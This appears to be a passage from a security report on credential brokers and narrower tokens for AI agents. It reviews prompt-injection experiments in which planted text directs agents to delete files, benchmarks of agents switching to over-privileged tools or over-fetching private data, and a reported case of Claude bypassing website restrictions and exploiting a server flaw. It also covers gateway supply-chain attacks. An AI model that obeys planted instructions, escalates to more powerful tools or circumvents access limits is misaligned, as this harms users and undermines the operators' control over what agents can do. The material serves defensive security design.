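To measure how much harm a narrower token prevents, an experiment has to separate the model's choice of a forbidden action from the service's decision to carry it out. For a request q, let C(q) be 1 if the request falls outside the task's permissions and 0 if it doesn't. Let E(q, p) be 1 if the service carries out the request under policy p, and 0 if it refuses or fails. Harmful execution is then

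H(q, p) = C(q) · E(q, p)

A narrower token can change E, but it can't change C once the model has chosen.

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) isolates the effect of the token by submitting the same request under several policies. If each policy had its own run of the model, the agent might happen to delete a file in one run and read it in another, and that chance difference would be mistaken for an effect of the token.

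The experiment used 128 handwritten scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In a typical case, the user wants a summary of a document, and planted text tells the agent to delete it. Five small models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, ran each scenario ten times on local hardware. The model first fetched the material with the planted text, then chose its next action. The test software froze that request, restored the starting conditions and submitted the request under four policies:

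- a broad token with no limits on actions or resources
- a token limited to the task's actions and resources
- the same limits on a token tied to a private key with DPoP
- the same limits, checked by a separate program called Open Policy Agent

If a policy refused the request, the model received the refusal and made one more decision. The table gives the results, with those for the ordinary limited token in the last column.

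| Model | Forbidden requests | Carried out with the broad token | Share of valid decisions carried out harmfully, broad token | Carried out with any limited policy | Safe next decision after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 0 | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 0 | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 0 | 78.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 0 | 53.9% |
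| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 0 | 100% |

The models made 2,054 forbidden requests. Of these, 405 failed even with the broad token, for reasons unrelated to permissions, so the narrower token prevented the other 1,649. None of the limited policies blocked a request that the task allowed.

A correctly enforced limit should produce zero, as Hagverdiyev acknowledges. Because the result was constant, replaying identical requests had no variation to cancel and gave no more precise an estimate than fresh runs would have. DPoP and the separate policy program could not improve on zero.

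The last column better shows how agents respond to a refusal. Qwen3 always continued safely, while Mistral did so only a little more than half the time. The remaining decisions were invalid, unauthorised or unsuccessful, but none of them did harm. However, any successful permitted action or decision to use no further tools counts as continuing safely, so an agent that gave up without writing the summary would pass. Hagverdiyev didn't score final answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often the user still got what they wanted.

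Hagverdiyev also wrote the correct permissions for every task in advance, which is the hardest part of a real broker's job. If the broker had wrongly included deletion, the limited token would have allowed it. Limiting actions and resources also doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted action. In an earlier pilot, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and the narrow token didn't stop the duplicate.

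The models sometimes overstepped without any attack. Llama 3.2 3B carried out one harmful action before it had read the planted text, and another in a control run with no planted text. A narrower token also helps against mistakes like these.

A smaller test used Llama 3.2 3B as the agent on six tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, three in banking and three involving calendar lookups. The benchmark recorded a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs under the broad policy and in none of 24 under the narrow one. The agent completed the user's task in five runs under the broad policy and six under the narrow one, so the narrow policy didn't noticeably reduce task completion.

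This is weak evidence about capable agents, because the model completed only 9 of 24 runs under either policy even without an attack. The planted text reached the model in only 15 of the attacked runs with the broad policy and 17 with the narrow one, and a third of all runs ended in invalid output. The tests with models hosted online also give little evidence, because those models never made a valid forbidden request for a token to block.

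### Counting the actions a hijacked agent can reach

*Delegation Without Trust* takes a different approach. It assumes that an attacker fully controls the model's output and counts the actions that remain open.

The test environment allowed 8,100 actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. In each of 2,000 randomly generated cases, a main agent delegated part of its work to a second agent, which an attacker then controlled. The second agent could perform all 8,100 actions if it inherited the main agent's broad token, but only 1.5 on average if a broker issued it a token limited to the delegated work. The broker took about 2.6 microseconds to check each call and 5.4 microseconds to issue each narrower token.

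The size of that reduction depends on the environment the researchers built. Twice as many combinations would have doubled the first figure and left the second unchanged. The main point of *Delegation Without Trust* is that the agent's reach depends on its task and no longer on the size of the company's systems.

The figure of 1.5 is also the average size of the delegated tasks, so reaching it requires a broker that can describe each task exactly and a service that can enforce the description. Real services often can't, and one of the minimal grants that Xu found for reading a project's metadata in BigQuery permits 286 methods. Counting actions also treats them all alike, although a single deletion took PocketOS offline.

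The test didn't use a live model, so it doesn't measure how an agent behaves after a refusal or whether it can still finish its work. The time per decision was measured on a laptop and includes checking a token's signature and limits, but not working out what the task needs.

The broker rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens and resisted 11 attempts to break its design, such as removing a restriction or using an expired token. A stolen token worked only when the attacker could also present the identity of the agent it belonged to. The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a related product called LLM Shield, and they haven't released the test broker.

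### Agents that reach for a more powerful tool

A refusal does more good if the agent accepts it. Several experiments have tested whether agents choose the least powerful tool that will do the job, and many agents don't.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Any of the six can complete the task, but three have more privilege than the task needs. In one task, the agent must record an employee's new manager. The ordinary tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. The more powerful ones write directly to the database or use master credentials to alter every company directory at once.

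The ordinary tools return a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the agent has five turns to deal with it. The benchmark records a failure if the agent uses a more powerful tool before it has tried all the ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors had a strong effect even on GPT-5.2, a fairly cautious model. It chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but switched to a powerful tool in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

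Silent downgrades could provoke the same behaviour, since an agent that doesn't expect a 403 error may treat it as another fault to work around. This is only a plausible guess, because ToolPrivBench deliberately used errors unrelated to permissions. A clear refusal might have a different effect.

Agents might also choose better if they could see how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 tasks on eight models. They labeled each tool with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege score from 1 to 10. They also tested an instruction to use the least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error, with and without the labels.

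By the benchmark's own measure, the labels halved Qwen3.5-397B's failure rate, from 38.4% to 19.1%. But that measure doesn't count the use of a powerful tool as a failure once the agent has tried all three ordinary tools, even though each of those works on a second attempt. Many agents tried every ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one.

The next table therefore counts any use of a more powerful tool, along with the tasks that the agent completed without one.

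| Model | Used a powerful tool: no help | Labels | Labels and instruction | Completed without one: no help | Labels | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
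| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the choice of a powerful tool. Combining labels with the instruction had a much larger effect, probably because the instruction gave the agent something else to do after an error. For two models, the instruction without labels led to more safe completions than the combination. The rate was 68.9% for GPT-5.2, slightly higher than with the combination, and 30.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, clearly higher.

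The effect came from the information about privilege, not the extra text. When the researchers replaced the labels with typical response times, no model improved on the benchmark's measure and some got worse. The privilege labels don't need to be very accurate. In a smaller test on two models, most of the improvement remained after the researchers replaced 30% of the numbers in the labels with random ones.

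Claude Sonnet 4.6 was so cautious that it completed only about a fifth of the tasks without help. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors and reported that it couldn't finish, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. A broker would be safe with such an agent, but the user would more often have to tell the agent to try again.

Newer models may well have different rates. The benchmark also gives agents permission to use all six tools. A broker that withheld the three powerful ones would reduce their use to zero for every model in the table. The results are still relevant to how a broker phrases a refusal. It could say that the refusal is final for this task, and that the agent should continue with the tools it has and tell the user what it couldn't do. None of these experiments tested such a message, but it would give the agent the same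 kind of direction that made the instruction effective.

### Reading more than the user asked for

Agents also overreach when reading data. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that handle private information fetch more of it than a request requires. For example, a banking agent asked to check a user's balance needs only one call, but it may also fetch the user's transactions and card details.

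The benchmark has 720 requests across eight areas, including banking, healthcare and email, with six tools in each. All seven models called too many tools on average. The ratio of tools called to tools needed ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also missed more of the tools it needed than any other model did, so its low ratio isn't a sign of good judgment.

How precisely the request was worded mattered most. The models kept almost exactly to the necessary tools when requests were precise, but called about 2.7 times as many when requests were vague. Asking an agent to "summarise the open issues" would probably be safer than asking it to "help me get on top of this repository", even if the developer wanted the same thing.

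Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple decision rule. Suppose that leaving out a needed tool has a cost of c⁻ and calling an unneeded one has a cost of c⁺. An agent that wants to minimise its expected cost should call a tool whenever the probability that the task needs it is greater than

τ = c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)

If leaving out a needed tool is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. An agent that follows this rule will call many tools it probably doesn't need, and a vague request will push more tools over the threshold. The rule fits the results, but nobody has shown that the models choose tools this way.

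Listing exactly the permitted tools in the prompt largely solved the problem. The ratio fell to 0.96, and the agents still called 95% of the tools they needed. But when the researchers added unneeded tools to the list, the agents used them roughly in proportion to the number added. If a broker rounds a grant up to the nearest available scope, the agent will therefore probably use some of the extra permissions.

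In a test on less precise requests, asking the agents to justify each planned call worsened the ratio slightly, from 2.28 to 2.42. Telling them to remove unnecessary calls lowered it to 1.74. The models could evidently find reasons for calls they didn't need, which is another argument for Hartman's rule that an agent's stated reason shouldn't count towards approval.

*OVERACT* strictly defines what a request requires, but some users like an agent to anticipate their next question. People who judged 340 of the extra calls considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. For precise requests, 93% were unwanted. A broker that blocks these calls will therefore occasionally annoy users, mostly after vague requests.

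### Working around a restriction

The benchmarks have agents choose among permitted tools, but agents on real systems sometimes find routes that nobody meant to offer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude got around limits in a tool for fetching web pages, or reached data that a site had restricted to people with a token or a paid account. In other cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.

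Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less serious than the security incidents it reported in July and September. It gives few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems. The cases show that such behaviour happens, but not how often, or how often an agent stops when it meets a restriction.

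When a broker downgrades a request, it narrows one token but leaves the agent's other means of access open, including any forgotten key like the one at PocketOS. The downgrade is more likely to restrict the agent if the agent runs in an environment with no other keys and can reach only a short list of sites.

The broker can also treat a refused write as a warning. If the agent was only supposed to summarise issues, an attempt to close one means the model has made a mistake or followed someone else's instruction. The broker could pause the task and show the developer the refused call. A broker that only issues tokens would need the server to report the refusal.

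Anthropic responded to its own cases by removing live web access entirely from its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Removing access is easier for a test than for a product, since many users want an agent because it can use the web.

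## What the intermediary costs and how it fails

A broker lets an agent keep working with less access, but the agent then depends on one more piece of software. The broker takes time to respond, and when it breaks, every agent that uses it may stop. It also needs maintenance whenever a service changes, and most designs give it credentials that would be valuable to an attacker.

### Where the delay comes from

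The policy check is usually quick. The test brokers described earlier made decisions in microseconds, and Hartman allows 10 milliseconds for an automatic approval. None of these figures comes from a gateway in daily use, where load and distance probably add more delay than the check.

A proxy adds a network hop to every call, while a minting broker adds a request for every token. Either may also have to wait for a person. For a task with n calls, k tokens and j approvals, the added delay is roughly:

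- proxy: n × (check + hop) + j × approval
- minting: k × (check + token issue) + j × approval

Suppose the developer's agent makes 40 calls in three minutes. If the check and the hop together take 15 milliseconds per call, a proxy adds 0.6 seconds in total. A minting broker that takes 200 milliseconds to check and issue each 60-second token also adds 0.6 seconds, because the task needs three tokens. If the developer takes two minutes to answer one approval prompt, that adds 120 seconds, 200 times as much.

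The proxy's delay matters for an agent that sends thousands of small database queries or moves large files, but much less for one that spends several seconds choosing each call. If an outside company hosts the broker, every token request has to travel farther. Hartman would shorten the trip by running parts of the broker near the agents.

The time spent on approvals depends on how well the broker estimates which permissions a task needs. If the broker wrongly withholds a permission from an agent that works overnight, the step-up request will time out and the agent may do nothing until morning.

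### Failing closed and failing open

A broker fails closed if it refuses access when it can't complete its checks, and fails open if it allows access anyway.

When a proxy fails closed, the agent's next call fails. If the broker mints tokens instead, the agent can keep calling the service during an outage until its token expires, which is why Hartman doesn't count the minting broker as a single point of failure. But if tokens last 60 seconds, an outage stops every agent within about a minute. An interrupted agent may leave its job half done or, like many models in ToolPrivBench, switch to a more powerful tool.

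Failing open keeps the task running but can remove the limits on the agent's permissions. If a proxy with a read-write credential failed open, it would forward every call without applying its rules, so anyone able to overload the proxy could get write access.

Google attributed its worldwide outage on 12 June 2025 to a policy change that contained blank fields, according to its report, quoted in Willison (2025). The change spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the component that checks requests against policies and quotas. Google then planned to rebuild this component to fail open, meaning that it could serve requests even when a check failed, according to a copy of the report posted by Ventrata, an affected customer. Failing open is reasonable for a quota, where a missed check usually leads to some excess use, but it is a bad default for permission to delete a database.

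Hartman requires the broker to fail closed if the decision point, the delivery point, the vault or the audit log is unavailable. If only the approval service is down, the broker still approves low-risk requests automatically and denies the rest. A proxy could extend this idea by keeping a short local list of harmless read operations to permit during an outage.

The draft has a "break-glass" procedure for emergencies. Two people must authorise it together, and it bypasses the decision point for a limited time, 30 minutes by default. The log still records each step, and a review must follow. Because the decision point normally narrows requests, the two people would have to set a suitable scope themselves. The procedure can't help if the vault, the delivery point or the log fails, and someone running a broker on a personal laptop may have no second person to ask.

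Hartman warns that pressure to restore service leads organisations to create undocumented ways around a broker that fails closed. A documented override makes this less likely, but only if it works quickly enough that people use it.

### Outages and upkeep at LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies run between their software and AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It mostly relays requests to models rather than tool calls, but it sits in the same position as a proxy broker. Its developers also publish unusually frank incident reports.

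In April 2026, a brief database fault could take down the whole gateway. When the database stopped responding, the gateway's reconnection code froze everything else, typically for 30 to 120 seconds. Kubernetes, which monitored the gateway's processes, killed them when they didn't respond, according to LiteLLM.

A September outage at one large customer began with a step that a developer had added to hide credentials in the gateway's records of failed requests. Because of how the step copied data, the records roughly doubled in size with every retry. When an AI provider kept failing and a supporting database was unreachable, one process grew to 61 gigabytes, and thousands of requests failed.

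Other incidents came from changes at the services behind the gateway. In February, the gateway blocked requests for a new Anthropic model for about three hours when they came from keys that customers had allowed to use any Anthropic model. It had updated its price list but not the separate list it used to check that permission. In July, new Claude models and Claude Code changed how they used certain instructions, and the gateway put those instructions in the wrong part of each request. The requests still succeeded, but the provider could no longer reuse most of the text it had stored from earlier requests. LiteLLM reports that daily spending doubled or tripled for the customers who noticed.

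A broker's scope map can go out of date in the same way. If it omits a new operation, the broker refuses legitimate work and somebody complains. The problem is harder to notice when a service adds an operation to an existing scope. For example, if the repository's server began letting holders of a label-editing scope close issues in bulk, a minted token with that scope would allow this too, but the broker's map wouldn't show it. A proxy that permits only listed calls would refuse the new operation until someone reviewed it. A company that relies on minting should therefore fetch each service's published scope file regularly and check for changes.

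### The March 2026 LiteLLM compromise

A gateway such as LiteLLM is an attractive target because it holds credentials for many services in one place. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched each machine it ran on for environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

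The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that an earlier attack had compromised and that LiteLLM's build system ran automatically. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, list three contributing factors: the build system fetched the scanner without pinning it to a specific version, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained permanent credentials for publishing releases. The scanner didn't need those credentials, so this too was a case of excess permission.

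LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate because PyPI carried out the quarantine. LiteLLM itself told everyone who had installed the package during a window of more than five hours to check their systems. Customers who used the official container image were safe because it fixed the versions of its packages.

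The total damage is unclear. Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, confirmed a breach that Fortune (2026) links to the attack. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) describes this figure as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification. Hartman's estimate of about 500,000 corporate identities covers the attackers' whole campaign, which also compromised other tools.

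The attack only partly fits Hartman's description of it as an example of what happens when one process holds many long-lived credentials, because the malware took whatever was on any machine that installed the package, including laptops that had never run a gateway. A flaw that LiteLLM disclosed in April is a clearer example. An outsider with no valid key could reach the gateway's database by sending a specially written login header. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026) says this could lead to access to the proxy "and the credentials it manages". Attackers were trying it within about 36 hours of the public advisory, according to ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026).

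In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer say the flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Some of those versions were already in use when they reported, after the March attack, that they had found no way to attack the gateway without logging in.

### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM's developers also ran an experimental platform whose agents proposed code changes on GitHub. In May, someone accidentally published a file containing the platform's master key. The team removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and take its GitHub token.

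The agents needed that token only to open pull requests. But it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and was "not scoped down", Jensen and Wang (2026) write in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. The attacker used it to take control of every repository, steal two engineers' tokens and disable protections on the repository that produces releases. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published a malicious version.

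Publishing a release normally also required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. The team had relaxed that rule the same week to release fixes faster, the kind of pressure Hartman warns about. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the malicious version had about 49,000 downloads and that the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours. This time the malware also took AI providers' keys from the gateway's database, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026).

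A token limited to pull requests in a few repositories would have made the release much harder to hijack, since it couldn't have disabled the protections. But it might not have stopped the attack completely. The attacker stole more tokens by adding code to branches and having LiteLLM's build system run it, and an agent that proposes code has to be able to create branches.

### Which designs would have limited the losses

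How much a thief gets depends on whether the malware reaches the agent's machine or the broker.

| Arrangement | Malware on the agent's machine can take | Malware on the broker can take |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | A session token that only the broker accepts | Every credential the proxy attaches to calls |
| Minting | Short-lived tokens | Each stored credential when the broker uses it |
| Delivery and revocation | Real keys, which work until revocation | Every key the broker delivers |
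| Authorization server | Reduced tokens, and any login token kept beside them | The power to issue tokens to any service that trusts the server |

On an agent's machine, a proxy or a minting broker would have made what the March malware found much less valuable. While running, the malware could still have requested more access through the broker, but only up to the agent's ceiling. No broker for agents would have protected the SSH keys and database passwords that people kept on the same machines for their own use.

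Malware on the broker is much worse. Hartman accepts that each credential must be in the delivery point's memory for a moment, so malware that runs there continuously can collect the credentials one at a time. Tying agents' tokens to private keys doesn't help, because the attacker takes the credentials behind those tokens.

Besides storing narrower credentials or using token exchange, a company can limit that loss by running separate brokers for separate departments. It should also pin the versions of the packages the broker uses and wait a few days before installing new releases. PyPI recommends both precautions to developers generally.

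After March, LiteLLM moved to short-lived credentials for publishing, which leave no permanent token for an attacker to steal. But in October the attacker controlled the accounts that start a release, so the system issued the credentials the release needed. A minting broker would likewise issue tokens to an attacker who controls the identity that requests them.

### Routes around the broker

A downgrade has no effect if the agent can find a credential with broader permissions, such as the forgotten token at PocketOS. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent there used that token after running into a credential mismatch. A broker's refusal might lead an agent to do the same.

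Hartman proposes three defences, based on experience with products that control how employees use cloud services:

- **Isolated secrets:** only the delivery point can reach the vault, and the agent's environment contains no other credentials.
- **Network rules:** firewalls block the agent from contacting protected services except through the broker.
- **Log comparison:** the operator looks for calls in a service's log that don't match anything in the broker's log.

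The network rule fits a proxy well but conflicts with the minting model Hartman prefers, in which the agent calls the service directly. The draft also suggests a small program beside the agent that checks for a broker-issued token before forwarding a call. That would resolve the conflict but put a simple proxy back in the path.

Comparing the broker's log with the repository's reveals a bypass only after it has happened. The repository's log might show, for example, that someone closed issue 12 with a token the broker never issued. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so an alert would have come too late to save it. Hartman also suggests putting fake credentials in the vault and raising an alarm if anyone uses one. A company could leave another fake credential in the kind of file where the PocketOS agent found its key, so that an agent that tried it would set off the alarm before doing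 any damage.

An agent may also reach a service that requires no credential. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible MCP servers and confirmed that 7,973 were live. Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication, 29% relied on static tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth.

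Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, so the 40% figure overstates how many are worth attacking. But one was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The search engines also can't find servers inside private networks, where an agent may have access that outsiders lack.

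*Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing MCP servers and found at least one authentication weakness in 380. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could test fully, so using OAuth doesn't guarantee safety. Narrower tokens can't protect a server that doesn't check tokens, so the agent's network has to block connections to that server.

### Revoking a token that is already in use

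If the operator notices that the developer's agent has followed a planted note, the broker can stop issuing tokens immediately. Cancelling a token that the agent already has is harder, because many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, and others reuse an earlier decision for a while. Hartman concedes that there will always be some delay in cancelling minted tokens at services that store decisions, but doesn't estimate how long it is.

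A token's lifetime limits the delay before a revocation takes effect. Suppose the agent makes two calls a second with a five-minute token, and the operator revokes it after one minute. A service that never learns of the revocation will accept up to 480 more calls. With a 60-second token, it would accept none because the token would already have expired. A proxy avoids most of this delay because it can refuse the next call itself.

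The longest delays come from people. The exposed LiteLLM key stayed valid for months because nobody finished revoking it. An expiry date would have disabled it automatically.

### Narrow grants that combine

Several agents with small grants can together do what none of them could do alone. Suppose one agent can read the company's private issues and write to a shared notes file, while another can read that file and post to a public chat. A planted note could lead the first agent to copy a confidential issue into the file and the second to publish it. Muruaga's gateway would miss this if the two agents worked in separate sessions.

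Hartman recommends a "correlation engine" that watches for such patterns across agents, and notes that a new one would need time to learn what is normal. The draft doesn't specify how the engine should work. A simple version would combine the footprints of all the agents and look for forbidden pairs, but in a large company some agent can always read private data and another can always send messages, so it would raise alarms constantly.

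A more useful version would track the data and raise an alarm only if the second agent had opened the file after the first agent wrote to it. A proxy could do this because those calls pass through it. A minting broker receives only token requests, so it would need the services' logs, and the chat message might already be public by the time it read them.

### Whether a gateway knows enough to judge a call

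AuthZed's *MCP authorization patterns* argues that a gateway is the wrong place to decide whether to allow an agent's call. The gateway receives a valid token and a request to a general address. It can't determine whether the user may change a particular database row, or whether the request contains a safe lookup or a deletion. AuthZed recommends that the MCP server check the user's permission for the specific resource each time it runs a tool. AuthZed sells a system for these checks, but part of its argument is sound.

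Suppose the company lets developers close only issues they opened. When the agent tries to close issue 12, the repository's server can look up who opened it. A gateway would need its own copy of that information, and the copy could be out of date.

But a gateway doesn't need that information to enforce a fixed limit. If this agent may never close issues, it doesn't matter who opened issue 12. The same is true of a rule against payments over $500. AuthZed's point about deletions also applies only to gateways that check only the address. Anthropic's git proxy, by contrast, reads each push to see which branch it would change.

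The service can also lack context, since it can check what the user may do but usually has no information about the task. If the developer did open issue 12, a check at the service would let the agent close it, even though the developer asked only for a summary. The broker is better placed to apply limits on the agent and the task, and the service to apply rules about individual records, so a company with sensitive data has reason to use both.

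### Choosing an arrangement

Some companies won't need a broker. An administrator can give the agent its own account at a service and set its permissions there. This avoids the extra component, but the agent then has the same permissions for every task.

| Condition | Arrangement it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The service's scopes are too coarse, or it issues only permanent keys | Proxy | It can filter individual calls and keep the key from the agent |
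| The operator must be able to stop an agent immediately | Proxy | It can refuse the next call |
| Agents make many calls or move large files | Minting broker | The traffic doesn't pass through the broker |
| Many agents need different access for each task, and the service offers suitable short-lived tokens | Minting broker | It can issue a different grant for each task |
| One agent does the same job every day | Permissions at the service | The grant rarely needs to change |
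| Access depends on who owns each record | Permissions at the service | The service has current information about its records |

These choices can differ within one company. A payments service may justify a proxy that checks the amount of every payment, while a minted read-only token is enough for the code repository.

If the developer has one agent that only summarises issues in one repository, a broker would be more trouble than it is worth. The developer can instead create a read-only token for that repository with an expiry date, and delete any keys with broader permissions from the machine where the agent runs.
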